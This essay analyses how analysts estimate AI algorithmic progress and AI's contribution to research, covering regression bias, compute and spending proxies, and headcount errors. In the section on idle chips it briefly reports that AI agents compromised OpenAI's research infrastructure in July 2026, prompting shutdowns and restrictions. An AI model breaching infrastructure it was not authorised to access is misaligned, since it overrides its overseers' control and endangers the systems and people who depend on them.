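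Whitfill ran simulations to estimate the size of the selection bias, using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set true progress in data efficiency at 45% a year and varied the correlation between data and algorithmic quality, running 1,000 simulations for each value. The regression estimate was 16.5% a year at a correlation of 0.5 and 93% at −0.5. These percentages are log rates, equivalent to annual growth factors of 1.57x for true progress and 1.18x and 2.5x for the two estimates. Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes seriously, since they depend on how much he let algorithms vary between laboratories.

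Whitfill also points to evidence that Ho and colleagues' actual estimate is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give an exponent on data (β) of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. Doubling the data cuts the data-dependent part of the loss by 23% with the larger exponent and by under 3% with the smaller one. The estimate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so Whitfill's first-pass conclusion is that progress was overstated about ninefold. If that correction applied to the whole 3x a year, dividing the log rate by nine would leave 1.13x a year.

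His own algebra suggests that selection can't explain the entire gap. The ninefold correction changes the exponent but not the estimated time effect. In the simplified equation behind the theorem, however, the regression still has to match the total fall in loss, so a larger effect for data means a smaller one for time. The fitted rate of progress in data efficiency was roughly 0.9 a year. After the full correction, algorithms would have contributed to the fall in loss only if datasets had grown by less than about 12% a year. Datasets surely grew much faster, so the correction would imply that algorithms got worse.

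Recording errors are an even less likely explanation. To shrink 0.37 to 0.04, they would have to be nearly three times as large as the real differences in dataset size around the trend.

Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. If they are right, a single exponent may not describe both their sample and the experiments. Selection could still explain part of the difference, and Whitfill notes that the two sets of results could differ for many reasons.

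### Estimates from benchmark scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids some of these problems by measuring the effect of compute within families of models. Meta trained each generation of Llama in several sizes with the same methods and data, so differences within a generation mostly reflect compute. Meta also published the details, so the compute figures are good. The effect of compute averaged 0.168 capability units per log unit across three generations of four models each. (These units are those of the paper's original scale, not the points of the Epoch Capabilities Index.)

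The next step applies that effect to other companies' models. Subtracting 0.168 times the natural logarithm of training compute from a model's capability leaves a score for its algorithms. Among leading models, this score rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing that by 0.168 gives 1.77, so a year of algorithmic progress raised capability as much as multiplying training compute by e^1.77, or about 6.

Errors in compute records still affect the second step. Recording half of a model's true compute raises its algorithm score by 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.12, equal to about five months of progress. Random errors of this kind should mostly average out, but if the records missed a growing share of compute over time, the estimate of algorithmic progress would be too high. The study left out models known to be distilled because their own training compute is a poor measure of what it took to create them. Undisclosed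 cases are harder to exclude. For example, Ho, who also wrote Epoch AI's essay, thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

The 95% intervals are 2x to 10x with the compute effect from the first Llama models, 1x to 10x with Llama 2, and 7x to 50x with Llama 3.1. The paper describes the Llama 3.1 result as more suspect but reports no strong reason to drop it.

A separate ordinary least squares regression in the same study gave 20x a year, according to Epoch AI's summary. If its variables were compute and release date, as in the regression analysed earlier, noise in the compute figures could explain the whole difference from 6x. With compute growing 5x a year, this would require a reliability of 0.74, or typical errors of about 1.8x when models differ from the trend by one log unit. Errors of that size are plausible. However, the intervals for the two results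 overlap, so chance or selection could also explain the difference.

Another version of the calculation follows only the models with the best algorithm scores at each date, and gives about 9x a year instead of 6x. A model can enter this group just because someone underestimated its compute, so the method is vulnerable to noise. Suppose ten models are equally efficient and their compute figures have 90% intervals of 3x. The model that looks most efficient will on average look 2.8x better than it is. If the intervals widen to 10x in a later period, the overstatement grows to 8.6x, and a study comparing the two periods would show threefold progress where there had been none.

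MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) also follows record holders, in this case the models that reached a given capability with the least compute so far. It finds progress of 16x to 60x a year for 2023 to 2025. The post leaves out proprietary models without good compute estimates, and its author says in the comments that he would usually expect this to make the estimate too low. But following record holders tends to select models whose compute was underestimated, which would make the estimate too high. The net effect is unclear.

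Estimates of algorithmic progress can be absurd when the models compared were released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly, apparently with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain each month would compound to 244 million-fold in a year. If both compute figures had 90% intervals of 10x, a fivefold difference between them would not be unusual even if the models had used the same training compute.

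The table gives the main estimates and the intervals reported for them.

| Estimate | Covers | Progress per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Initial training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly initial training | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly initial training | 6× | 1× to 50× (across Llama families) |
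| MIRI, author's overall guess | Mostly initial training | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's 2026 best guess | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Ho's later figure of 10x is higher partly because it includes improvements made after initial training. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day. Industry figures are in a similar range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about 4x a year.

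The estimates agree that progress is fast, but they don't provide much independent confirmation. Several use the same compute database, and most would be too high if the database missed a growing share of the compute.

### Experiments on where the gains came from

Ho finds his own estimate of 10x a year hard to reconcile with the changes in model design. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so that rate would make its methods about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Besides better data, he thinks the gain may come from improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

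Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this possibility by training small models themselves, so the compute was known. They began with a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and changed one component at a time, measuring how much more or less compute it took to reach a fixed loss. Most changes gave gains of less than 2x. If the separate gains were independent, they would multiply to 21.7x, including the gain from moving to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM. Models that combined the changes gained only 7.9x, so the separate gains overlap.

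They then trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve of loss against compute for each design. The Transformer's curve was steeper. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. In a second comparison, the curves for a modern Transformer and one without most of the improvements made since 2017 were almost equally steep, so those improvements reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size they tested.

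Gundlach and colleagues also calculated the effect of a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Advice published in 2020 allocated too much of any extra compute to model size and too little to data, and a 2022 study corrected it. Following the old advice wasted little compute in small runs and more in large ones.

The estimate of historical progress extends these results along the compute trend for notable models. That trend reached about 10²² operations in 2023, less than the leading models of that year used.

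| Source of gain by 2023 | Factor | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Corrected balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes worth the same at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| *Total* | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, which is equivalent to 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the 2024 study implies a gain of 22,000x, which is 6.5 times the total. Better data, other innovations or error would have to account for the difference. In a later post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates algorithmic progress at only about 1.6x a year when data and model size stay fixed.

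The 88% figure depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's essay, commenting on an earlier version of the work, notes that the LSTM runs used under 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves have to hold for several more orders of magnitude. The two changes still account for most of the log gain if the difference in steepness is 25% larger or smaller. But Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't rule out that LSTMs would scale better with more careful tuning. Their experiments also left out data quality and everything after 2023, including reinforcement learning.

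Ho offers some evidence against scale as the main explanation for recent progress. In early 2026 he observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data drove the improvement. This argument depends on accurate compute records. If they missed a large rise in the compute used for reinforcement learning, training compute may have grown more than he observed.

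### Gains that belong to both algorithms and compute

Even perfect records wouldn't determine how much of a scale-dependent gain to credit to algorithms. Suppose a new algorithm multiplies effective compute by 10 in small training runs and by 100 in large ones, and a laboratory adopts it while moving from small runs to large ones that use 1,000 times as much compute. Relative to the old algorithm in small runs, effective compute rises by a factor of 1,000 × 100, or 100,000.

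An analyst who values the algorithm at the old scale credits it with 10x and compute with the other 10,000x, which gives algorithms 20% of the growth on a log scale. Valuing it at the new scale credits it with 100x and compute with 1,000x, which raises the algorithms' share to 40%. The disputed factor of 10 required both the algorithm and the larger runs, so an analyst can't use the data to assign it to either one. The analyst could adopt the convention of splitting it equally, which would give algorithms 30%.

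Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77x at the scale of 2017 and 352x at that of 2023, although the two figures are for slightly different versions. Most of the increase came from training larger models with a design that already existed. A study that measures progress against LSTMs would still count the increase as algorithmic progress.

In a starker example, Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same design, a Transformer with a mixture of experts. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but does not grow when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because their advantage over it is always 2x.

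This matters for forecasts in which AI systems take over research while the supply of chips stays fixed. If past gains depended on ever larger training runs, the historical rate would overstate future progress under those conditions. Cunningham and colleagues mention, however, that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because laboratories kept scaling up. With fixed compute, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

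Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the bias exists but thinks it is small in the figures AI companies use. He guesses that a company compares its new algorithms with those from the previous year or so, not with a design from a decade ago. Compute grows only a few-fold in a year or so, so the benefit of a new algorithm can't grow much with scale over that period.

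He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the apparent gain is about 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, the company should test the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the resulting model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5x.

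Davidson's argument is convincing for year-to-year comparisons inside a company, which also knows its own training compute. But even in his example, the log rate falls by about a quarter, from 1.20 to 0.92. That fall would lower a return to research of 1 to 0.76, below the threshold for self-sustaining progress. His defence also doesn't extend to the 3x a year that Cunningham and colleagues use for calibration. That figure comes from a single regression over eleven years in which training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude, so it may include much of the growing advantage of Transformers over the models they replaced.

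## Research compute as a missing input

To estimate AI assistance, an analyst needs to know how fast research compute has grown. Analysts usually substitute the training compute of released models, because public databases already contain it. This is a poor substitute because laboratories find better algorithms by running experiments, most of which never become a product, and the compute for experiments can grow much faster or slower than the compute for final training runs.

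OpenAI's recent models show how misleading the substitute can be. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025. Someone tracking only those two models would have recorded a fall in OpenAI's compute in a year when its total computing capacity more than quadrupled.

### The share that goes to final training runs

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of this paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

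The $5 billion is partly a guess. Press reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. Assuming one year would raise the share of final runs to only about 12%, and assuming three would lower it to only about 8%. The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI allowed for 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. These ranges imply a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion.

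Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these figures with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Excluding one family of video models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind those models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar ratio for OLMo 3, an open family of language models.

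These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations would be different. Experiments use chips less efficiently because jobs fail and machines sit idle between runs. If experiments get half as many operations per dollar as final runs, final runs with 10% of the spending perform 18% of the operations.

As with coverage, only a change in final training's share of compute biases the accounts. If the share fell from 15% to 10% in one year, the compute spent on everything else would rise from 5.7 to 9 units per unit of final training, so the growth of final training compute would understate the growth of research compute by 0.46. With a weight of 0.45 on research compute, the estimate of AI assistance would be 0.21 too high. There is only one estimate of the share per company, covering about a year, so outsiders can't tell whether it has changed.

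### Total compute, chip stocks and chip sales

A laboratory's total compute is a better guide because it at least includes the experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years. Its data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, growth of about 3.1x a year. Because newer chips do more computing per watt, capacity measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents grew faster, from 103,000 to 1.7 million, or about 4.1x a year. Measuring compute by electrical power would therefore understate its growth by 0.29 a year.

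For other laboratories, analysts often use worldwide figures instead. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives a growth rate of 3.3x a year since 2022. Cunningham and colleagues round this down to threefold and use it as the growth in research compute. Although the headline refers to capacity, Epoch AI fitted the trend to the computing power sold each quarter. With later data, Epoch AI found that quarterly additions grew about 6x in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024.

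Researchers run experiments on all the chips a laboratory has, including those it got last year, so the stock of chips is the right measure. Annual chip sales add to this stock, but the two grow at the same rate only after sales have grown at a steady rate for some time. Suppose that sales grew sixfold a year until 2023 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, and that nobody retired any chips. The stock would then grow 3.1-fold in 2024, 2.7-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in 2026. Using sales in place of the stock would understate compute growth by 0.21 in natural log units in 2024 and by almost nothing two years later. If sales growth had sped up instead, using sales would overstate compute growth.

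The worldwide stock has other problems as a proxy. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute doesn't go to the leading laboratories, so the laboratories' compute can grow much faster than the total, as OpenAI's has. Epoch AI's sales data also starts at different dates for different chip designers (2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others), so a simple sum would count the addition of each designer to the data as growth in the stock.

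*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) takes an older approach. It estimates the stock of all computing power in the United States, not just AI chips, and assumes that AI research used a constant fraction of it, though Douglas and Verstyuk themselves doubt this assumption. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If AI's share of computing power grew in proportion to Nvidia's share, AI compute grew by 0.15 a year more than they assumed. Because their model gives compute a weight of 0.20, the correction adds 0.03 a year to predicted progress. This would raise the contribution of computing power, about 0.07 a year in their model, by over 40%.

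The next table lists the growth rates an analyst might choose from, including the spending and US figures discussed below.

| Proxy | Growth per year | Log growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 1.61 |
| OpenAI's capacity in H100 equivalents, 2023–2025 | 4.1× | 1.41 |
| Anthropic's compute spending, since 2023 | 4× | 1.39 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide, since 2022 | 3.3× | 1.19 |
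| US physical AI compute, 2023–2025 | 3.1× | 1.14 |
| OpenAI's electrical power, 2023–2025 | 3.1× | 1.13 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | 1.10 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.92 |
| US spending on AI compute, 2023–2025 | 2.4× | 0.89 |

The highest and lowest rates differ by 0.72. At a weight of 0.45, that difference changes the estimate of AI assistance by 0.32, more than the entire 0.27 in the first accounting example. Some of the spread is real, since the rows cover different companies and years, but an analyst who needs a figure for one laboratory may still have to pick from this list.

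### Customers, idle chips and changes in allocation

Even an exact figure for a laboratory's total compute includes the chips that serve its customers. OpenAI's reported spending for 2024 implies that about 74% of its compute went to R&D ($5 billion, against $1.8 billion for running models). Epoch AI estimates that the split was roughly even in 2025. Total capacity grew about 4.5x that year, so compute for R&D grew only about 3.1x. Treating the total as research compute would overstate its growth by 0.39 and understate AI assistance by 0.17. The calculation is rough because it applies shares of annual spending to year-end capacity, but an error of this size could easily arise for a laboratory with a fast-growing business.

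The error could also go the other way. If a laboratory lost customers and gave the spare chips to its researchers, research compute would grow faster than total compute.

Chips can also sit idle, or do work that has little to do with better algorithms. In July 2026, OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply, although the company owned or rented at least as many chips as before. Over the next two and a half weeks, most reinforcement learning experiments with its newest class of model, Astra, tested safety and security improvements. Idle chips and chips running these tests would all count as R&D compute.

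In August, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run Astra, and the compute allocated to Astra-class work fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers shifted compute to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that total compute for the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. Anyone tracking compute by model would have mistaken what was mostly a reallocation for a collapse in research.

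Investment figures can also overstate growth in current compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI during the year, but that some of the money paid for future capacity, such as data centre leases and power contracts. When investment accelerates, it grows faster than the compute researchers can use, so an analyst who treats it as current compute will subtract too much for compute's contribution to progress.

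### Converting spending into quantities

Companies preparing to sell shares have to publish their spending, so spending may become the best-documented input. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Part of that spending served paying customers, who brought in $17 billion that quarter, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

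A dollar buys more computing power each year, so spending grows more slowly than compute. To get the quantity of compute from spending, the analyst has to remove the change in prices, as national accounts do for buildings and machines.

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) show how much growth in spending on compute can differ from growth in its quantity. They used estimates of US data centres' electricity use to work out how many hours each type of AI chip ran. They then multiplied those hours by each chip's speed to get the quantity of computing, and by rental prices to get its value. In 2024 and 2025, the value grew by about 144% a year and the quantity by about 213%. In log terms, these rates are 0.89 and 1.14, so the price of computing fell by about 22% a year. Mistaking spending for quantity would understate compute growth by 0.25 a year and add 0.11 to the estimate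 of AI assistance.

Korinek and McKelvey's price index holds the rental price of each type of chip constant, so it falls only because users switch to newer chips. They mention that compute prices have been rising. If every chip's rent rose 20% in a year, an analyst who divided a laboratory's real spending by the index would count the higher rent as extra compute and overstate growth by 0.18 log points. They also assumed that half of all compute went to R&D throughout, so they can't show whether research compute grew faster or slower than the total.

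Physical compute is a more appropriate measure of research input than Korinek and McKelvey's quality-adjusted AI output, which grew by over 2,000% a year. Their adjustment for training assumes that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so using the adjusted figure would count algorithmic progress both as research output and as part of the input meant to explain it. Jones's model already includes the effect of existing algorithms on further research through β.

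If only total research spending is available, the analyst needs one price index covering both staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing index fits, because compute prices fall quickly and wages don't. They also found no time series of total R&D spending to apply an index to. The table shows the effect of choosing different indexes, assuming that research spending and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, compute prices change by −0.25 and wages by 0.05, and compute makes up 45% of spending.

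| Price index used | Price growth | Growth of research effort | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Wages only | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Wages and compute, weighted by spending | −0.09 | 1.18 | 0.93 |
| Compute only | −0.25 | 1.35 | 0.81 |

The weighted index is the correct one here. A general wage index would put the return above 1, on the wrong side of the threshold for self-sustaining progress. The weights also matter, because costs fall faster for a laboratory that spends more on compute, but they aren't always available. Epoch AI tried to break down the spending of three AI companies and couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

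### Whether compute and staff can replace each other

Adding up staff and compute with fixed weights is correct only when the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, equals 1. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a shortage of one matters less because more of the other can make up for it. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back research.

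Suppose the weight on compute starts at 0.45, and research compute then quadruples while staff double. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, σ, is 0.5, the weight falls to 0.29, because extra chips add little without people to plan experiments. If σ is 2.58, the weight rises to 0.56. A subtraction that kept the weight at 0.45 would credit compute with too much progress in the first case and too little in the second.

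The 2.58 comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, who tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies minimise costs, then

**ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)**

so σ is the slope in a regression of one ratio on the other. Staff numbers came from the data provider PitchBook, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and compute prices from the rental cost of the chips each company was probably using. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of each company's notable models in a year and took a third of the total. A press report had put OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024 at a ratio of 1 to 3, and they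 applied this to every company and year.

The regression gave 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and staff strong substitutes. But an experiment may need to be nearly as large as the latest models to be informative, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version that replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as research compute divided by training compute. This added training compute to the regression and changed the estimate to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

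The second estimate provides little information about research compute because Whitfill and Wu always recorded research compute as a third of training compute. Once the regression holds training compute fixed, recorded research compute can't vary, so the slope reflects only how staff numbers moved with relative prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they were in effect assuming a constant number of frontier experiments and that this estimate could be badly wrong.

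The first estimate is fragile for other reasons. With a different way of calculating compute prices, it falls below 1, to 0.89. With data only from 2020 onward, it is 1.49, but the standard error of 0.67 is too large to rule out complements. Compute became cheaper and training runs became larger throughout the period, so the regression may also reflect two trends that happened to coincide. The results don't settle whether staff and compute are substitutes, and they give an analyst no strong reason to replace fixed weights.

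### If true research compute is many times the recorded figure

One objection to this study is that its figures for research compute are far too low. Its method implies that OpenAI used about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations for research in 2023 and 2024, which would have cost roughly $30 million, but OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. The study's 1-to-3 ratio of research to training compute seems to be part of the problem. It treats all $3 billion of OpenAI's "training" spending as training, while Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million paid for final runs. On that estimate, other R&D used nine times as much compute as final runs, rather than the third that the ratio assumes, so true research compute was about 27 times the recorded figure.

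The reply is that a wrong level needn't matter. Let q be true research compute divided by recorded research compute. The regression equation holds for the true amount, q × recorded compute, so moving q to the other side gives

ln(recorded compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) − ln q

If q is always 27, the last term is part of the constant, and the slope is still σ. The slope is also still σ if q differs between companies, because the regression includes a separate constant for each company. If q varies from year to year, the estimate is still right on average as long as the variation is unrelated to relative prices.

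If q does change with relative prices, the regression attributes its effect to them:

**estimated σ = true σ − δ**

Here δ is the percentage change in q that accompanies a 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices. If cheaper compute leads laboratories to run more experiments for each final training run, then q rises, δ is positive, and the estimate of σ is too low. For example, if wages rise tenfold relative to compute prices while q triples, δ is ln 3/ln 10, or about 0.48. A true σ of 1.2 would then be estimated as 0.72, and labor and compute would look like complements when they are substitutes.

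The opposite is also possible. The training compute of leading models grew 4x to 5x a year over the decade. If research compute grew only 3x a year while training compute grew 4.5x, q would have fallen about 58-fold in ten years. With the same tenfold change in relative prices, a true σ of 0.82 would then appear as 2.58. This would require final runs to have taken only about 0.2% of R&D compute at the start, which seems low, and a smaller fall in q would explain only part of the result. But we can't rule this scenario out without a record of research compute over time, which is missing.

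### Compute for AI systems that do research

Data on AI labour are even scarcer. OpenAI has published some usage figures for 2026, but they don't form a series that could be used in the accounts. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using over $600 of coding-agent work a day, and the heaviest-using tenth were using over $7,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this usage was doubling roughly every month.

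These figures value usage at the prices OpenAI charges customers, not at what it costs to provide, so we can't use them to fill in the missing spending share. Converting them into a quantity of AI labour would also require a price index. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI output at a fixed level of benchmark performance falls about 16-fold a year. Whether to apply that index to research work is a matter of judgement. If AI labour is a tenth of research spending, the choice changes the measured growth of research effort by 0.28 a year.

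The same chips may also be counted twice. OpenAI describes the compute its internal coding agents use as part of its research compute. If a laboratory's figure for research compute includes these agents, the subtraction attributes some of their work to compute and understates AI assistance. Suppose agents go from 0.1% to 10% of research compute in a year. Compute for experiments then grows by 0.10 less than the total, and at a weight of 0.45 the estimate of AI assistance is about 0.05 too low.

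## Headcount as a measure of research labour

The remaining input is research labour, which analysts usually measure by counting a laboratory's employees. The accounting, however, is based on hours of research work, adjusted for skill. A headcount includes people who negotiate office leases on the same basis as people who design training methods, and it doesn't measure how long either group works. If researchers' working week rose from 50 to 60 hours within a year, research labour would grow by 0.18 in log terms (ln 1.2), with no change in headcount.

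When headcount grows faster than research labour, the estimate of AI assistance is too low, and when it grows more slowly, the estimate is too high.

### How fast staff numbers have grown

Most public estimates of headcount growth at the leading laboratories are between 2x and 3x a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures in that range from Epoch AI for 2023 to 2025, and from Whitfill and Wu for Anthropic and OpenAI between 2022 and 2024. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an online essay, gives 2.4x for Anthropic, 2x for OpenAI and only 1.4x for Google DeepMind.

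Anthropic's headcount is the best documented. The company began 2023 with 85 employees and had 300 later that year, according to The Information. It had about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its stock-market listing filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is a 5.6-fold rise in 21 months, or 2.7x a year. From the start of 2023 to September 2026, headcount grew almost exactly threefold a year. OpenAI seems to be growing more slowly. It planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 during 2026, a 1.8-fold increase, according to Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

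Combining counts from different sources is risky. Since 2023, media reports have put OpenAI's headcount at about half the figure given by market research firms. An analyst who took the count for the start of a year from a research firm and the count for the end from a newspaper could record no growth when staff had doubled. The latest staff counts may also be older than the latest financial figures, as Epoch AI found for both Anthropic and OpenAI. If staff triple every year, using a six-month-old count as the current one lowers a year's recorded growth by 0.55 in natural logs.

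### Who the count includes

Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database of figures from company statements and the press, is meant to count full-time permanent staff. Its count for OpenAI includes many people in support roles. Its count for Google covers only the main AI division, so it can miss people who do the same jobs elsewhere in the company.

Sales staff matter more for growth rates, because their share seems to be rising. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reported in March 2026 that sales and related roles made up 31% of open positions at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research roles made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

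Suppose a laboratory has 100 employees, of whom 60 are researchers, and grows 2.7-fold in a year, with researchers making up 12% of the new hires. It ends the year with 270 employees and about 80 researchers, a 1.34-fold increase in researchers. At a weight of 0.55 on labour, using total headcount as the measure of labour makes the estimate of AI assistance 0.39 too low. This is an extreme case. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and the research category may leave out engineers who build the systems that researchers use.

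Contractors create the opposite error if their work grows faster than the permanent staff. Many produce training data, and they should be counted among the inputs because better data counts towards measured algorithmic progress. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings for human data work at xAI but no dedicated data-labelling roles at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, which suggests that most laboratories buy this labour from outside. If a laboratory's staff grow from 1,000 to 2,000 while its contractors go from doing the work of 200 people to that of 1,200, total labour grows 2.7-fold instead of twofold, and the estimate of AI assistance is 0.16 too high. If the laboratory later puts those contractors on its payroll, headcount jumps without any extra work, and the error reverses.

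Acquisitions also make headcount jump. When a laboratory with 1,000 employees buys a company with 200, its log headcount rises by 0.18. If the new employees keep working on their old product, research labour hasn't changed, and the estimate of AI assistance is 0.10 too low. If they are researchers who join the laboratory's projects, research labour has grown, and the error arises only if they are missing from the records.

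### Skill, experience and outside ideas

As in national accounts, a headcount makes the residual too high if average skill is rising and too low if it is falling. Douglas and Verstyuk count people in computing occupations and assume that their average skill stays constant, citing the steady premium of real wages in these occupations over general wages since 1970. But average skill could still change at a single company that grows from 85 people to 5,300, even if it is stable across the occupation.

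Pay is an unreliable way to correct headcount for skill, because the cost of share awards can rise with a company's valuation even if its staff are no better. Anthropic's staff cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per employee each month, according to Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. In the first half of the year, staff costs were 5.9 times what they had been a year earlier. If headcount grew at its average rate of 2.7x, cost per employee more than doubled. Pay in company shares accounted for nearly three quarters of the increase, so it isn't good evidence that the average employee had become twice as productive.

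Economists avoid this problem by weighting groups of workers by their relative pay at the same date, but this requires staff numbers and pay for each group. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish staff numbers by seniority, separately for researchers and engineers, but pay data would still be missing.

New employees also take time to become useful. If each one contributes nothing for six months and then works at full speed, steady growth in staff numbers causes no error, because the effective workforce is the headcount of six months ago and grows at the same rate. But if growth slows from threefold to twofold a year, recorded log growth falls to 0.69 at once, while the effective workforce still grows by 0.90 over the next year because people who joined before the slowdown are starting to contribute. This makes the estimate of AI assistance 0.11 too high. A hiring boom has the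 opposite effect, which is larger if experienced researchers spend time training the newcomers.

Laboratories also use ideas that other laboratories and universities publish. If half the research labour behind a laboratory's progress is outside the company and grows by 20% a year while the laboratory's own research staff triple, the total grows only 2.1-fold. Counting only the laboratory's own researchers would then make the estimate of AI assistance 0.20 too low. If competitors start keeping their results secret, the useful total grows more slowly and the error gets larger. The estimate would be too high if outside research were growing faster than the laboratory's own.

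### Errors that cancel

Suppose a laboratory's total staff triples while the share doing research falls from 60% to 40%. For every 100 original employees, the number of researchers rises from 60 to 120, so it only doubles. Total headcount therefore overstates the growth in researchers by ln 3 − ln 2, or 0.41. If research labour has a weight of 0.55, the estimate of AI assistance is 0.22 too low.

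In an earlier example, research compute grew fourfold but the records showed 2.5-fold growth, an error of almost the same size in the opposite direction. The table puts the two errors together, again assuming a return to research of 1. Its columns are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| | As recorded | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (3×) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Staff (3× or 2×), weight 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
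| Research compute (2.5× or 4×), weight 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| *AI assistance, the remainder* | 0.08 | 0.09 |

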